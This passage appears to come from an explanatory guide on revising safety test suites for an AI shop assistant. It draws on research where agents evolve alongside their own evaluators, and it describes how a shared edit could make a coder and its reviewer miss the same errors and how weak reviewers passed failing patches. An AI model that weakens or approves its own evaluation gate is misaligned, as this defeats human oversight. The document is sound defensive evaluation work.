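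Results on mathematical proofs were mixed. The best evolving system averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 3.73 for the search with fixed evaluators and 4.07 for a hand-built system. But it earned full marks on only 48.3% of its proofs, compared with 55.0% for the hand-built system. Its lead in average score also disappeared without the grader that had evolved alongside it.

A smaller experiment shows why a fixed evaluator can limit a search. With a reviewer that never changed, the paper writer eventually got all 75 of its test papers accepted, so the reviewer could no longer help it improve.

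### Why this is not yet a safety gate

Iacob and colleagues built the system to improve performance, and none of their experiments tested whether the agents became safer. On DeepSWE, 83% of the accepted code changes affected parts shared by the coder and the reviewer or changed both roles. This makes the search efficient, but it could also weaken a gate, because a single edit could make the coder and the reviewer miss the same errors.

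An evaluator can also beat its predecessor and still be poor. The DeepSWE search promoted seven reviewers. The first six accepted between 82% and 100% of patches that failed the benchmark's tests. The last accepted 20.8% of the failing patches but only 35.0% of the working ones. A safety gate should therefore set minimum standards for an evaluator, such as catching 95% of known wrongful refunds while passing 95% of proper ones.

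Training an evaluator on its past mistakes can also make it too strict. In the search with fixed evaluators, the paper reviewer accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate for human-written ones. To correct this kind of bias, the evolving system collected AI-written papers that an old reviewer had accepted and rewarded the next reviewer for rejecting them. The new reviewer accepted both kinds of paper at similar rates. But it accepted only 32% of the human-written test papers, when 50% deserved acceptance, and its accuracy fell from 84% to 80%. So if the shop adds fraud probes after an incident, it should also add similar requests from honest customers.

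The researchers acknowledge that the anchor limits what their evaluators can learn to measure. It keeps the evaluators from drifting, but a weak or biased anchor can mislead them. If the shop's anchor set has no gift refunds, a judge that evaluates gift refunds badly could still win every comparison.

### A procedure for changing a safety suite

The shop could change its suite in six steps:

1. Keep a permanent core of probes for serious harms and past failures. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running a frozen set of this kind after every change of model or prompt and every major change to the documents that the system searches.
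2. Add probes after an incident or before the assistant gains a new ability.
3. Give the new suite a version number and freeze both its probes and its scoring software.
4. Score the same frozen candidates with the old and new versions.
5. Examine every decision that changes.
6. Get approval from people outside the loop before the new version takes effect.

Suppose a stranger finds an order number on a discarded parcel label and persuades the assistant to send the refund to a different card. The shop adds 15 probes about refunds to different cards, ten from fraudsters and five from honest customers. It also changes a scoring question from whether the customer has given the order number to whether the customer has given "a detail that matches the order".

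Staff then take five candidates from the gate's records and score each one three times. They change the scoring before adding the probes so they can tell which of the two causes each change in the gate's decisions.

| Candidate's update | Old probes, old scoring | Old probes, new scoring | New probes, new scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: adds a note about delivery dates | Accept | Accept | Accept |
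| B: lets customers choose the card for a refund | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| C: refunds missing parcels without asking for any details | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| D: accepts a postcode if the customer has lost the order number | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| E: shortens the greeting | Accept | Accept | Accept |

The old and new suites each accept three of the five candidates, so the totals don't show either change. The new suite rejects B because of the new probes. Staff read the tool logs and find that B sends money to the fraudster in nine of the ten fraud probes, so they uphold the rejection. If B is already in use, they must also roll it back.

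D passes because of the new scoring question. A postcode counts as a detail that matches the order, but the customer's neighbours know it too, so the shop has accidentally loosened its standard. Staff rewrite the question to require either the order number or both the postcode and the email address on the account. When they score all five candidates again, only the decision on B differs from the original.

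Five candidates are enough to illustrate the method but not to approve a suite. A revision that wrongly changed one decision in ten would leave all five decisions unchanged 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The shop should use as many stored candidates as it can, including some known to be harmful and some that barely passed or failed.

Some decisions will change by chance, particularly if a model does the scoring. When Zhang and Yang replaced a judge with its newer version, 27.3% of the proposals in its top 30% changed, but 18.2% changed even when they ran the newer judge twice. The shop should score the candidates twice with the old suite to see how often decisions change when the suite doesn't. Scoring by program can be much more stable. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) re-graded 6,006 stored results and got the same verdict on 5,999. All seven differences came from one task whose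 list of tests had changed.

Staff should also check that every probe ran. Liu found that a general-purpose agent had appeared 13 points worse than a specialised one on an airline benchmark because the software had graded only 51% of the general-purpose agent's conversations and recorded the rest as failures. At the shop, the same kind of fault could make an unsafe system look safe. An identity probe passes if the tool log contains no refund, so a test that crashes before it starts would count as a pass.

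### Who should approve a new version

The assistant can suggest probes, but it must not approve them, because the suite belongs to the protected layer. Pu and colleagues say that any revision of a system's behavioural requirements needs authorisation and a check of its effects on safety and people. Someone waiting for a particular candidate to pass shouldn't approve probes alone either. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording the rule for accepting a release before the comparison begins, since otherwise a team could excuse a fault in a version it favours and reject another version for the same fault.

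At the shop, the fraud team could approve new identity probes, and customer service could check that honest customers can still get refunds. Adding a probe might need approval from one team, but removing one or loosening its scoring should need approval from both. After a serious incident, the fraud team could block similar changes immediately while it prepares new probes.

### Keeping old results comparable

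A new suite needs a new baseline. Suppose the reference snapshot passed 276 of the original 300 probes, or 92.0%. It passes six of the 15 new ones, so its score on the new suite is 282 out of 315, or 89.5%. The score fell only because the suite changed. If the current assistant passes 290 of the 315, or 92.1%, it is 2.5 points above the snapshot on the same suite. Comparing it with the snapshot's old score would hide almost all of that difference.

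*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends using both the old and new suites for a time and reporting results on the probes they share. The permanent core gives the shop one continuous record, and scores on the other probes should carry their suite's version number. *Anytime Solver Evaluation with a Normalized Signed Primal Integral* (2026), which concerns optimisation software, follows a similar rule. When a better solution is found, it goes into a new, named reference set so that earlier scores don't silently change. The Red Queen Gödel Machine erases outdated scores because they would misdirect its search, but the shop should keep its own as a record of why it accepted each update.

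Sometimes a probe's correct answer changes. When the shop shortens its returns period from 30 days to 14, 2 April is no longer the correct return deadline in the probe about boots delivered on 3 March. Staff should retire that probe and add a new one instead of editing the answer. That way, the old results still make sense under the old policy, and anyone reading the record can see when the standard changed and who approved it.
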